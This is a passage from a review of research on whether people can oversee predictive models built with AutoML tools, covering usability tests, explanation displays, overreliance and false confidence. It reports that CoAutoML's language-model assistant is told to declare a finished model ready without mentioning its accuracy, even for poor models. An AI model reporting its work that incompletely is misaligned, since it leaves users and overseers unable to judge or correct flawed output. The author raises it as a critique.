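More worryingly, some students reported that links to their finished models sometimes failed or opened a model that somebody else had built. An overseer could read every chart on the page carefully and then approve a different model from the one on display. These students noticed because they had just built their own models, but a manager who had only received a link might not. The default layer should therefore show a model's name, target and creation date.

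Danial then tested version 1.0 on 108 crowdworkers, most of whom said they had almost no experience of machine learning. It scored below average for usability by the questionnaire's standards. After a redesign, 272 other crowdworkers tried version 2.0, which scored "good" for practicality and "excellent" overall. About three quarters reported building a model in under five minutes.

Everyone in the second test used version 2.0, so there was no comparison group. Their ratings can only be compared with those from the earlier test of version 1.0, where about 40 percent of participants were computer science students or graduates, compared with 7 percent in the second test. The redesign probably made the tool easier to use, since the ratings rose a lot, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

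Average agreement with a statement that the AI is very reliable and that "I can count on it to be correct all the time" also rose, from 2.59 for version 1.0 to 3.94 for version 2.0 on a five-point scale. This should worry an overseer, although Danial counts it as an improvement in perceived reliability. No useful predictive model is right all the time, so people who agreed had either misunderstood the model or were answering only the part about reliability. A tool for overseers should aim for a low score on this item.

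Two of the ratings of the explanations also seem to contradict each other. On a seven-point scale, people who used version 2.0 gave the same average, 6.04, to the claim that they could follow the AI's decision-making step by step and to the claim that they would need more information to understand the explanations. Perhaps many of them clicked through the 30 items without much thought, or somebody scored an item backwards. Either way, the headline figure for explainability deserves less weight than a sample of 272 would suggest.

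The crowdworkers built a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and had to use the five tabs to find the most important input and to say how survival was related to passenger class and sex. The accuracy of their answers would have been a better measure than the times, ratings and comments that the thesis's evaluation concentrates on. But even correct answers would not have proved much, because plenty of people already know that women and first-class passengers were more likely to survive. A fairer test would use a dataset whose patterns people couldn't guess.

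### DashAI

DashAI is a free tool for building models without writing code. Users load a dataset, train models in one part of the program and open another part for explanations, which include partial dependence plots, permutation importance and SHAP values.

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested whether the order of presentation mattered. They recruited ten novices and ten people with machine learning expertise. Half of each group produced and interpreted the three explanations one at a time, and the other half produced all three and interpreted them together. Everyone then rated eight statements about the explanations, covering qualities such as completeness and usefulness.

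Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (U = 38, p = 0.38). U compares every person in one group with every person in the other, 100 pairs in all, and counts the pairs in which the person from a given group gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half. The count was 38 for one arrangement and 62 for the other, and it would be about 50 for each if the arrangement made no difference.

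With ten people in each group, one arrangement would have had to win at least 77 of the 100 pairs to count as significantly better at the usual 5 percent level, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. It gives no reason to prefer explanations in steps, but it also doesn't show that the two arrangements are equally good. The study measured satisfaction, whereas in the experiment on property recommendations, detail in steps did best on the quality of people's critiques.

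Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict what the system would do. The experiment can't support this, because everyone saw explanations. People may have felt just as confident after training a model and reading its score without explanations. The trust questionnaire's internal consistency, which measures how well the answers to related questions agree, was also low, at 0.60. Researchers usually want at least 0.70.

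Completion rates for the explanation tasks ranged from 80 to 100 percent. To succeed, participants had to get the explanation on screen and interpret it aloud, but the published criterion did not require the interpretation to be correct. Someone who looked at a SHAP chart for a customer likely to cancel a contract and read it the wrong way round could still have passed. Participants had also just watched a video on how to read each chart, an opportunity few managers would have.

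One of the ratings suggests that some people did misread the displays. The median participant strongly agreed that the explanations "show me how accurate" the model is, although none of the three displays does. Permutation importance comes closest, but it shows how much worse the model gets when the software shuffles a column, not how accurate the model was to begin with. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and one that is right 95 percent of the time can produce similar-looking charts.

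This rating has more innocent explanations. Participants had opened a page of results earlier in the session and may have remembered the score. Some may have taken the statement to be about whether the explanations were accurate, which is how Abarca and colleagues describe the result. But if people did believe the charts had shown them the model's accuracy, they had less reason to look for it. An interface could prevent this by printing the error rate above every explanation.

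Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Experts were more critical of missing detail. If the difference is real, the people least able to judge an explanation are the easiest to satisfy, and developers who try to raise novices' ratings may be pursuing the wrong goal.

### CoAutoML

In *CoAutoML*, Starkova and Howley (2026) went further than the other developers in designing for complete beginners. Their tool has a chat window on the left, a workflow in the middle and a diagram for test cases on the right. A language model runs the chat and writes the code that builds the predictive model. The workflow has five stages, and each appears only when the user reaches it.

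| Stage | What appears | What the arrears officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload | A preview of the file and a short description | Notice that it is the wrong spreadsheet |
| 2. Domain knowledge | The software's assumptions about the important columns | Delete "payment plan agreed" |
| 3. Test cases | Boxes for the inputs and the expected answer | Enter tenants whose outcomes are known |
| 4. Task review | The inputs, target, objective and evaluation metric | Correct a wrong target |
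| 5. Model building | An Overview tab, an Advanced tab and a button to run the test cases | Compare the model's answers with the expected ones |

The second stage is unusually promising for oversight because it calls for knowledge that a domain expert has and the software lacks. Here, an arrears officer could point out that staff fill in the "payment plan agreed" field too late for it to be useful.

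The third stage applies Yang and colleagues' idea of test-driven machine teaching. Before the model is built, users write a few example inputs with the answers they expect. The software uses these examples to work out what the user wants to predict. Once it has built the model, it runs the same examples and shows each prediction next to the expected answer. In Starkova and Howley's illustration, a farmer enters the fertiliser and nitrogen level for a crop and expects a yield of 3.6, and the model predicts 3.58.

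A test case lets users compare the model's answer with something they already know, which a SHAP chart does not. If the arrears officer enters a tenant with irregular pay who fell behind last winter, and the model predicts "will pay", the officer has found an error without needing to know statistics. One participant said the evaluation metrics "didn't really mean anything", but that seeing the expected and predicted answers side by side made things much clearer.

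Sixteen people tested CoAutoML, and 13 of them had little or no coding experience. Each received one of four prediction tasks: Californian house prices, house prices in a smaller dataset, a flower's species or a student's final grade.

Participants first filled in a form with the information that an existing language-model AutoML tool requires. No one correctly identified the evaluation metric. One person suggested "a difference of how close it is to an expected average", a reasonable attempt that the software could not use. CoAutoML avoids this problem by choosing the metric itself and showing it at the fourth stage. This helps beginners, but the software then decides which mistakes count most, and someone who could not name a metric is unlikely to object to its choice.

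With CoAutoML, the median participant had a trained model less than ten minutes after uploading the data. One session failed because of a software error. All the others produced a model, even though the participants could not have filled in the form.

### Two test cases

The software required at least two test cases, and most people entered two, with averages from 2.0 to 2.3 depending on the task. Two cases can expose a terrible model but are a weak check on a mediocre one. The housing model is correct for 86 percent of tenants. If the arrears officer tested two tenants at random, there would be a 74 percent chance (0.86 × 0.86) of seeing no errors. The officer would need to test 20 random tenants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

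The officer could do much better by deliberately choosing tenants who fell behind on rent. The model misses 45 percent of them, so testing five would give a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one miss. The interface could ask for these cases with a prompt such as "Enter five tenants who surprised you by missing rent."

The check is also fair only if the model was not trained on the cases used to test it. The written instructions for CoAutoML's assistant tell it to ask for two or three observations "from your data", meaning the data that the user has just uploaded. The software may then use the same rows to build the model, and a model that had only memorised those rows would pass the test perfectly. To avoid this, the officer would need to choose tenants who are not in the spreadsheet, or the software would have to set the chosen rows aside before training.

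Three of the 16 participants thought the test cases were the training data. One of them said, "I don't think its trustworthy unless I add a lot more observations." That person had misunderstood how the model learns, but was right to want more cases. Another participant wondered why anyone had to type in examples that were already in the dataset, then decided they were needed "to see if the machine learning actually worked".

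Typing in test cases seems to have made some people think harder about the data. A participant working on grades noticed a student who had studied a lot but done badly, and said they would never have spotted this if a button had filled in the case. Another entered one very high and one very low example, then considered adding something in between. So the obvious improvement, filling in the test cases automatically, could remove part of the benefit. Starkova and Howley suggest that the software could add one example automatically, which would leave people to write the rest.

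The other stages caught mistakes less reliably than their design might suggest. Four people skipped some of the assumptions about columns, even columns they had added themselves. This did not harm their models, because the column names were easy to understand. The study did not test a misleading column like "payment plan agreed", so its results don't show whether the second stage would catch one.

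One participant working on grades set up the task to predict a numerical exam score instead of the letter grade it called for. To catch such errors, the assistant describes the plan in plain language in the fourth stage and asks whether it is right. But it is easy to agree to a plan that sounds roughly like what one asked for, and the participant confirmed this one despite being among the three with more coding experience.

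### Where CoAutoML puts the score

The fifth stage has the clearest example of progressive disclosure. The Overview tab, which opens by default, shows progress messages and then a large button labelled "Test it Out!" The Advanced tab shows the models and data preparation the software tried, the best score, and the downloadable code.

Most people spent little time on the Advanced tab unless the researcher prompted them, and several found it confusing or intimidating. Two participants with more technical experience valued it. This fits the usual argument for progressive disclosure, because beginners could avoid a page they did not want and experts could still find it.

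But the Advanced tab also contains the model's score, so someone who stays on the Overview tab can finish the process without learning how accurate the model is. The assistant can explain the Advanced tab to anyone who asks, but its instructions for announcing a finished model do not mention accuracy. Whether the model is good or bad, the assistant is supposed to say that the system is ready and can now do what the user wanted, and to offer an example to try.

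Some of the models were inaccurate. The four flower models were right every time, but that dataset is a standard exercise for beginners. The four usable models for student grades were right 39 percent of the time on average. Starkova and Howley do not say how common the most common grade was, so it is unclear whether this beats guessing that grade every time. For Californian house prices, the average error was $1.47 million, more than a typical house in the state costs, though they give no prices from the dataset to compare it with. They report these figures to show that beginners can get a working model, and do not claim that the models are good enough to use.

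At the end, people rated their confidence in doing machine-learning tasks on their own with the tool, and the median was 6 out of 7. Their awareness of how the AI analysed their data was lower, with a median of 3.

The study doesn't establish that CoAutoML made people overconfident, despite the median confidence of 6 and the accuracy of 39 percent. The median covers all 16 participants, including those whose flower models made no mistakes, and there is no separate figure for the four people with the poor grade models. The question was also about operating the tool, and a person can rightly feel able to build another model while doubting the one they have just built.

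The figures are still a warning sign. A model that is right 39 percent of the time would get both of two fresh test cases right only about 15 percent of the time, so most of the four people should have seen at least one wrong prediction, unless their test cases came from rows the model had already learned. It would be useful to know how they interpreted it. Someone who sees one wrong answer out of two might conclude that the model is poor, or that they happened to pick a difficult student. They could have used the 39 percent figure in the Advanced tab to decide between these explanations. Moving that number to the Overview tab, next to the score for always guessing the most common grade, would give beginners very little extra to read.

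### What usability tests reveal about oversight

Usability tests show whether people can find a chart and understand its numbers, which they must do before they can use it to question a model. H2O AutoML seems to have failed many of its users in this way. The tests also show which layers people open without encouragement. Many users of both ATMSeer and CoAutoML did not open the deepest layer, even though the two groups were very different. A designer can reasonably conclude that an important warning should not go there.

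A good result is much harder to interpret, because most of these measures would come out the same for a bad model. Suppose someone had scrambled the outcomes in the data behind VisAutoML's test, making its Titanic model worthless. People would still have finished in under five minutes, and the usability score would hardly have changed, because the tutorials and buttons would have been the same. Ratings of trust and satisfaction might have fallen if people had noticed something strange in the charts, but nobody tested this. Of all the features in the three beginners' tools, only CoAutoML's test cases were likely to alert a user to the problem.

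High usability could make oversight worse. A tool that takes someone from a spreadsheet to a deployed model in five minutes removes delays in which they might have had second thoughts or asked a colleague. This is speculation, since none of these studies followed a model into use. But until someone measures usability and oversight together, an excellent usability score isn't even weak evidence of good oversight.

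Measuring oversight would require changing the experiments. Researchers could give half the participants a sound model and the other half one with a known fault, such as the housing model with "payment plan agreed" left in, and ask everyone whether they would approve it. They would then need to compare approval rates for the two models rather than only count rejections of the faulty one, because someone who rejects every model would catch every fault but be useless as an overseer. If 80 percent of people approved the sound model and 75 percent approved the faulty one, the interface would be helping very little with oversight, even if it scored well on usability.

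Such an experiment would also need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose it used groups of ten, the size DashAI's developers used, and eight people approved the sound model but only five approved the faulty one. That would be a big improvement on approving both equally, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

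## Do these displays help people understand a model and catch its mistakes?

The usability tests measured how people felt about a tool and whether they could operate it. Other researchers have tested outcomes that matter more for oversight, such as whether people feel they understand a model, can predict what it will do, and reject its output when it is wrong. One of these can improve without the others. An adviser may feel that she understands the rule that flags rents above 40 percent of income, and correctly predict a flag at 45 percent, but still wrongly accept that flag for a tenant whose benefit goes straight to the landlord and whose rent is never late.

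### Feeling and knowing

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 online participants a model that graded applicants to a master's programme, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Most participants knew little or nothing about algorithms. One group saw only a list of the attributes the model used. Two groups could browse fixed examples of applicants and decisions, and two could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to the decision.

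Every participant took a 12-question quiz on what the model would do. Three questions hid the names of the attributes, so nobody could answer them from a general belief, such as that good grades help. The Titanic test of VisAutoML had no such questions.

| What people saw | Quiz score (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (of 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
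| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable examples | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable examples and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces raised quiz scores, but by their own figures the small rise for fixed examples without a chart could be due to chance. Only the adjustable examples clearly raised people's ratings of their own understanding, so the chart helped people who browsed fixed examples learn something without making them feel they understood more. People with a degree got about one more question right but did not rate their understanding higher. Those who were familiar with technology gave themselves higher ratings, but their quiz scores were no better.

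Even the best group spent almost 12 minutes on the quiz and got more than a third of the answers wrong. The quiz also couldn't test whether people would notice a bad decision, because the applicants were invented and the "correct" grades were the opinions of two of the researchers.

*Keeping Designers in the Loop* tested whether showing people a model's mistakes helped them understand its trade-offs. The model predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Of 286 participants, some saw a confusion matrix, which is a table counting correct and incorrect predictions, some read the same counts in sentences, and the rest had no display. Two questions tested whether people understood trade-offs such as the fact that detaining fewer people who would not reoffend means releasing more who would. People without a display got 37 percent of these answers right, compared with 56 percent for the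 matrix and 66 percent for the sentences. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

Self-rated understanding was only slightly higher with a display (about 5.5 out of 7) than without one (5.3). A head of service's claim to understand a model's trade-offs is therefore weak evidence that they do.

After using a display, 22 percent of people trusted the model more and 25 percent trusted it less. Their comments suggest that this was because they had different standards. One thought that accuracy of around 70 percent was "fairly good", while another called it "a large error rate". It could also be that some people had trusted the model too much or too little and were correcting for it. Thirty percent of the people without a display also changed their minds, just from answering the questions.

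More recent work also found that people can benefit from a display they find harder to understand. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with various kinds of help. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the other kinds but made more accurate decisions with them. The benefit came mainly when the AI was right, so the counterfactuals helped people follow good advice more than resist bad advice. Explanations that showed the influence of each input, as SHAP does, did not raise accuracy.

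Quizzes and ratings miss much of what people misunderstand. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about a system that sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work. Austria's employment agency had piloted the system but never put it into regular use. Everyone saw the same flow chart and got further information through text, a conversation with the researcher or interactive controls. They then explained the system in their own words and discussed whether it was fair.

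The conversations engaged people more and let the researcher hear how their understanding developed. People could generally discuss fairness afterwards, but the quality of their arguments depended on how well they had understood the system. The study had only about ten people per format, too few to show which format works best. But it suggests a quick check for the housing office. Before approving the model, the head of service could explain it back to the arrears officer, who would probably notice a misunderstanding, such as the belief that the model predicts whether a phone call would help.

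### Knowing the rule and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that people can predict a model's output without catching its errors. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

In the first experiment, 998 people had a model and 252 did not. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. For each apartment, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. For the apartments in the main comparison, all versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the presentation.

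People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. They would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see it. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

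An invented apartment has no true price, so we can only infer that the model's prediction was a mistake, though the inference is reasonable. People who had no model gave lower estimates. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms provides firmer evidence. People who saw the model's formula made larger errors in estimating its price than people who saw only the predictions, and both groups did worse than people with no model.

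Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to think about, so they overlooked the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, the disadvantage almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People could use the formula to work out what the model would predict, but to find the mistake they also had to think about the apartment itself. A housing adviser who concentrates on a screen of SHAP values could similarly fail to think about the tenant.

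### Learning where a model fails

Instead of learning a model's rule, people can learn which cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion to a longer study by Bansal and colleagues, describes this knowledge as a function:

$$m: x \to \{T, F\}$$

For each case, a person either trusts the AI to get it right or does not. Together, these judgments form a mental version of the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. People build up this mental version by seeing many cases. It is never perfect, but *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* reports that it can greatly improve the joint performance of a person and an AI.

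*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had made the AI players fail in specific situations. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood this knew when not to use the AI. They could also lure the enemy out of that corner and then use the AI safely.

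The game was easier for its players because its failures followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Most of the tenants the housing model misses have irregular pay, and the arrears officer could review that group by hand, but no rule that simple describes the model's remaining errors.

Updating the model can make this knowledge misleading. The current model misses 60 tenants with irregular pay and 30 others. Suppose the officer runs the search again and gets a model that misses 40 of each. The new model misses ten fewer tenants overall, so the tool ranks it higher. But if the officer already finds all the tenants with irregular pay by hand, the number missed by both the model and the officer rises from 30 to 40. An AutoML tool that can replace a model in minutes should therefore show which groups the new one gets wrong, as well as its score.

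Learning which cases a model gets wrong also requires feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found signs that people worked better with an AI when they received explanations and also learned how cases turned out. The housing office would wait six months to learn the outcomes. Even then, they would be misleading, because if a phone call prevents a tenant from missing rent, a correct prediction looks wrong.

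People also have to notice when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. A change in the mix of cases, such as taking over an estate full of pensioners, is called covariate shift. *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examines how people rely on models when this happens, but most experiments leave it out. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) points out that researchers usually split one dataset at random, so they test people on cases much like the ones the AI learned from. The AI does best on such cases, so these experiments may underestimate how much a person could add when the cases are less familiar.

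A warning on the screen can help people notice a model's mistakes. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned a measure of how unfamiliar a case was to the model into a confidence score. People making medical decisions relied on results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one. This is useful if the score is good, but people who simply follow it will also reject correct answers about unusual patients and accept wrong ones about ordinary patients.

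### A staged reveal

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it accompanies. In the first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing picture. For each puzzle, they chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

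| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. The explanation then made them slightly more confident without improving their accuracy. Some of that added confidence may have come from looking at the same puzzle a third time, because no group got a third look without an explanation. The sample of 27 people was also too small to rule out a modest benefit to accuracy from the explanation.

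Explanations did not help people recover from the AI's mistakes either. In 206 trials, a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and the AI was wrong in 98 of these. People were right in 33 of those 98 trials after seeing the AI's answer, and in the same number after seeing the explanation.

These disagreements also show why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to individual cases. People saw on the screen that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, a figure that roughly summarized two AI systems, which scored 87.9 and 62.5 percent. In the 206 trials where people disagreed with the AI, it was right only 52 percent of the time. A housing adviser who disagrees with the model but gives way because it is "86 percent accurate" may be similarly misled, because that figure includes all the easy tenants on whom the two would have agreed.

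Participants seem to have relied partly on their own confidence when deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. They adopted the AI's conflicting answer 82 percent of the time when their confidence in their first answer was lowest, but 36 percent of the time when it was highest. Relying on confidence this way is sensible only if the people who feel most confident are more often right.

### Pictures and arguments

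Cohen and colleagues then compared displays on two tasks. In the first, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles. In the second, 80 students each answered ten logic questions like those used in US law school admissions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They measured how often students accepted the AI's correct answers, and how often students chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

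| Task and display | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
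| Logic: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people without AI help were right 24.6 percent of the time. Every form of AI help raised this to between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences between forms. Showing probabilities led to more than twice as many recoveries as showing language-model explanations, but with 20 people in each group, the differences in recovery could be chance (p = 0.055). The p-value is close enough to the usual threshold to justify a larger study.

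People did much better on the logic questions with language-model explanations than with any other display. These explanations were also the only display that helped them outperform the AI alone, which was right 60 percent of the time.

The gain was not mainly a gain in catching errors, however. Since the AI was right on six questions out of ten, overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.6 \times \text{acceptance} + 0.4 \times \text{recovery}$$

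Compared with the AI's answer alone, the explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 26.7 points and recovery from wrong ones by 20 points. Accuracy rose by 24 points, 16 of them from higher acceptance and 8 from higher recovery. Each group faced 80 wrong answers, and even with the best display people failed to correct 42 of them.

The size of the improvement is also less certain for recovery than for accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for both measures on the logic task, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Going by the counts alone, 38 recoveries out of 80 is probably a real improvement over the 22 with only the AI's answer, but the difference from the 29 with expert explanations could easily be due to chance.

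Self-rated understanding would have been a poor guide to the recovery rate. People who saw language-model explanations gave similar ratings of their understanding on the visual puzzles (4.1 out of 5) and the logic questions (4.4), but their recovery rate was almost three times as high on the logic questions.

### Why results differ between experiments

One obvious reason is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can follow the argument step by step. With a visual pattern, the reader first has to translate the verbal explanation back into shapes. But the two tasks also used different AI systems. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several answers, which showed people that its answer was uncertain, while on the logic questions it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments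 can't separate these causes.

I think of the ability to check an explanation as the most useful distinction for designers, though no experiment here tested it directly.

Readers can check each step of a logical argument against the passage on the screen, but other explanations give them nothing to check against. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. Written reasons led people to accept more of its wrong answers. Neither written reasons nor highlighted phrases made people significantly more accurate, and both made them slower. A written reason for calling praise effective is largely another opinion, and it can sound just as convincing when the AI is wrong.

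*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar failure. People who saw only the AI's predictions relied on the correct ones more than the wrong ones. Adding explanations from a language model increased reliance on both, and average accuracy did not improve.

Advisers can only partly verify the housing model's explanations. If the screen shows "high rent relative to income", an adviser can check the rent and income on file, and may find that one is out of date, but can't check whether a high ratio will make this tenant miss rent. This kind of display should therefore help advisers find wrong data more than it helps them find a bad rule.

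Experiments also disagree because they measure different things. In the study of tutors' praise, people who saw written reasons went wrong on 75 to 80 percent of the cases that the AI got wrong. These cases were hard, and people without the AI went wrong on slightly more than half of them, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence of overreliance.

The recovery rate, by contrast, can understate how often people notice the AI's mistakes. The visual puzzles had eight possible answers, so a person could notice that the AI was wrong, choose another wrong answer, and be counted as failing to recover. With a yes-or-no model, rejecting the wrong answer is enough to recover.

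Trust is a worse measure than either of these, because it may rise even when the AI doesn't deserve it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. It classed the interventions' effects as positive in seven cases, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Almost all of the studies used novices, so the mixed results are not simply due to experts behaving differently.

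### Professionals and a visible fault

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with people who make such decisions at work. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

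About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The screen graded every characteristic with plus and minus signs, so users of the generic AI could see that it rated men higher than women. The researchers also told these users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals using the generic AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Without an AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. Showing people the generic AI's fault, and even warning them about it, did not stop it from affecting their choices.

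They absorbed some of the AI's bias even though they ignored much of its useful advice. Even when its recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time.

The experiment measured discrimination and agreement with the AI, not whether people could spot a wrong prediction. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to follow a biased recommendation if they thought it was accurate. This limits what the experiment shows about their ability to recognise bias, but makes it more realistic, because employers also reward results. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained of getting no feedback on whether decisions had been right.

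### When a person improves on the model

Averages over many experiments are not encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a meta-analysis, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers had found a smaller loss of 0.23 in 2024.

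The results varied greatly, and more than 90 percent of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average therefore poorly predicts how any particular interface will perform. It also covers many kinds of AI and many tasks unlike approving a loan. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes a model safer.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out the conditions under which the combination beats both sides. Suppose the final decision is always the shared answer when the person and the AI agree. It follows from their definitions that

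$$\text{gain over the AI} = \Pr(\text{good override}) - \Pr(\text{bad override})$$

A good override replaces a wrong AI answer with a right one, and a bad override does the reverse. If a housing adviser overrules the model 100 times and is right 40 times, the office makes 20 more errors than the model would have made alone. Overrides reduce errors only if the adviser is right in more than half of them.

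Catching a model's mistakes is harder when the model is better, because fewer of its answers need correcting. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found signs of what they call a "dominance trap", in which people corrected the AI less when it was much more accurate than they were. People can still improve the results if their mistakes are different from the AI's. For example, the arrears officer may be less accurate than the housing model overall, but know things about tenants that are not in the spreadsheet.

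### Approving a whole model

Nearly all of these experiments were about single predictions, while a head of service has to judge a whole model. That is easier in one respect. To spot a wrong prediction, a person has to work out the truth about one case, often with little information. A table of test results already lists the model's error counts for 1,000 tenants, and the head of service only needs to read it. The failures in the puzzle and apartment experiments are therefore weak evidence that people can't judge a model from its error counts. The better scores in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* are more relevant, although even the best group there got a third of the trade-off questions wrong.

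Those participants also chose a model from a range, which is close to what an approver does. Their choices varied widely when they had to weigh overall errors against differences between groups, with 22 percent choosing the smallest difference and 17 percent the fewest errors. For race, moving from one end of the range to the other cut the difference between groups from 158 errors to 21 but raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. If these counts cover all 3,000 defendants in the dataset, the model with the smallest difference was wrong more often than a coin toss would be. People can have good reasons to accept more errors for fairness, but they should know when a model has become worse than guessing, and a line on the display could show this.

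An approver's summary can also affect the people who later use the model. According to Cau and Spano, several experiments have found that people agree with an AI more often when they see a higher accuracy figure, though one experiment on loans found no effect. If the head of service tells advisers that the model is 86 percent accurate but leaves out the errors for each group, they may rely on it too much for tenants with irregular pay.

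Findings about single predictions matter most when an approver counts on staff to catch the model's errors later. Suppose the head of service approves the housing model on condition that an adviser checks each flagged tenant before phoning. The model flags 160 tenants in the test data, 50 of them wrongly. The adviser could catch those 50 errors but not the 90 tenants the model misses, because nobody checks tenants who aren't flagged.

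If the advisers did as well as the best group on the logic questions, accepting 89.2 percent of correct outputs and rejecting 47.5 percent of wrong ones, they would cancel about 24 of the 50 needless calls but also about 12 of the 110 useful ones. Total errors would fall from 140 to 128, but the number of tenants who fall behind without a call would rise from 90 to 102.

Having the advisers check every output would be worse. At the same rates, they would correct about 67 of the model's 140 errors and overturn about 93 of its 860 correct answers, leaving 166 errors. Real advisers might do better because they know the tenants, or they might defer more to a model that is usually right. The office could test this by having advisers check some past cases before the head of service decides whether to rely on their checks.

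## How do displays of model behaviour create false confidence?

False confidence is confidence in a model, or in one's understanding of it, that exceeds what the evidence supports. A head of service who feels certain about a model has no reason to ask for a trial before approving it. False confidence often begins with how people read a display, but a careful reader can also get it from a misleading explanation, a score that the automated search has inflated, or a first screen that leaves out the bad news.

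### In the reader

Many people believe they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP values give people the same illusion about a model.

The participants, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders on a crowd-lending site. A table listed 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red or blue colouring showed whether each of the model's seven inputs raised or lowered the risk. Participants could bring up another 16 requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. They repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 (able to name its inputs) to 7 (knowing how particular values and combinations of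 values matter). Forty people did this with a researcher watching by video, and 107 did it alone online.

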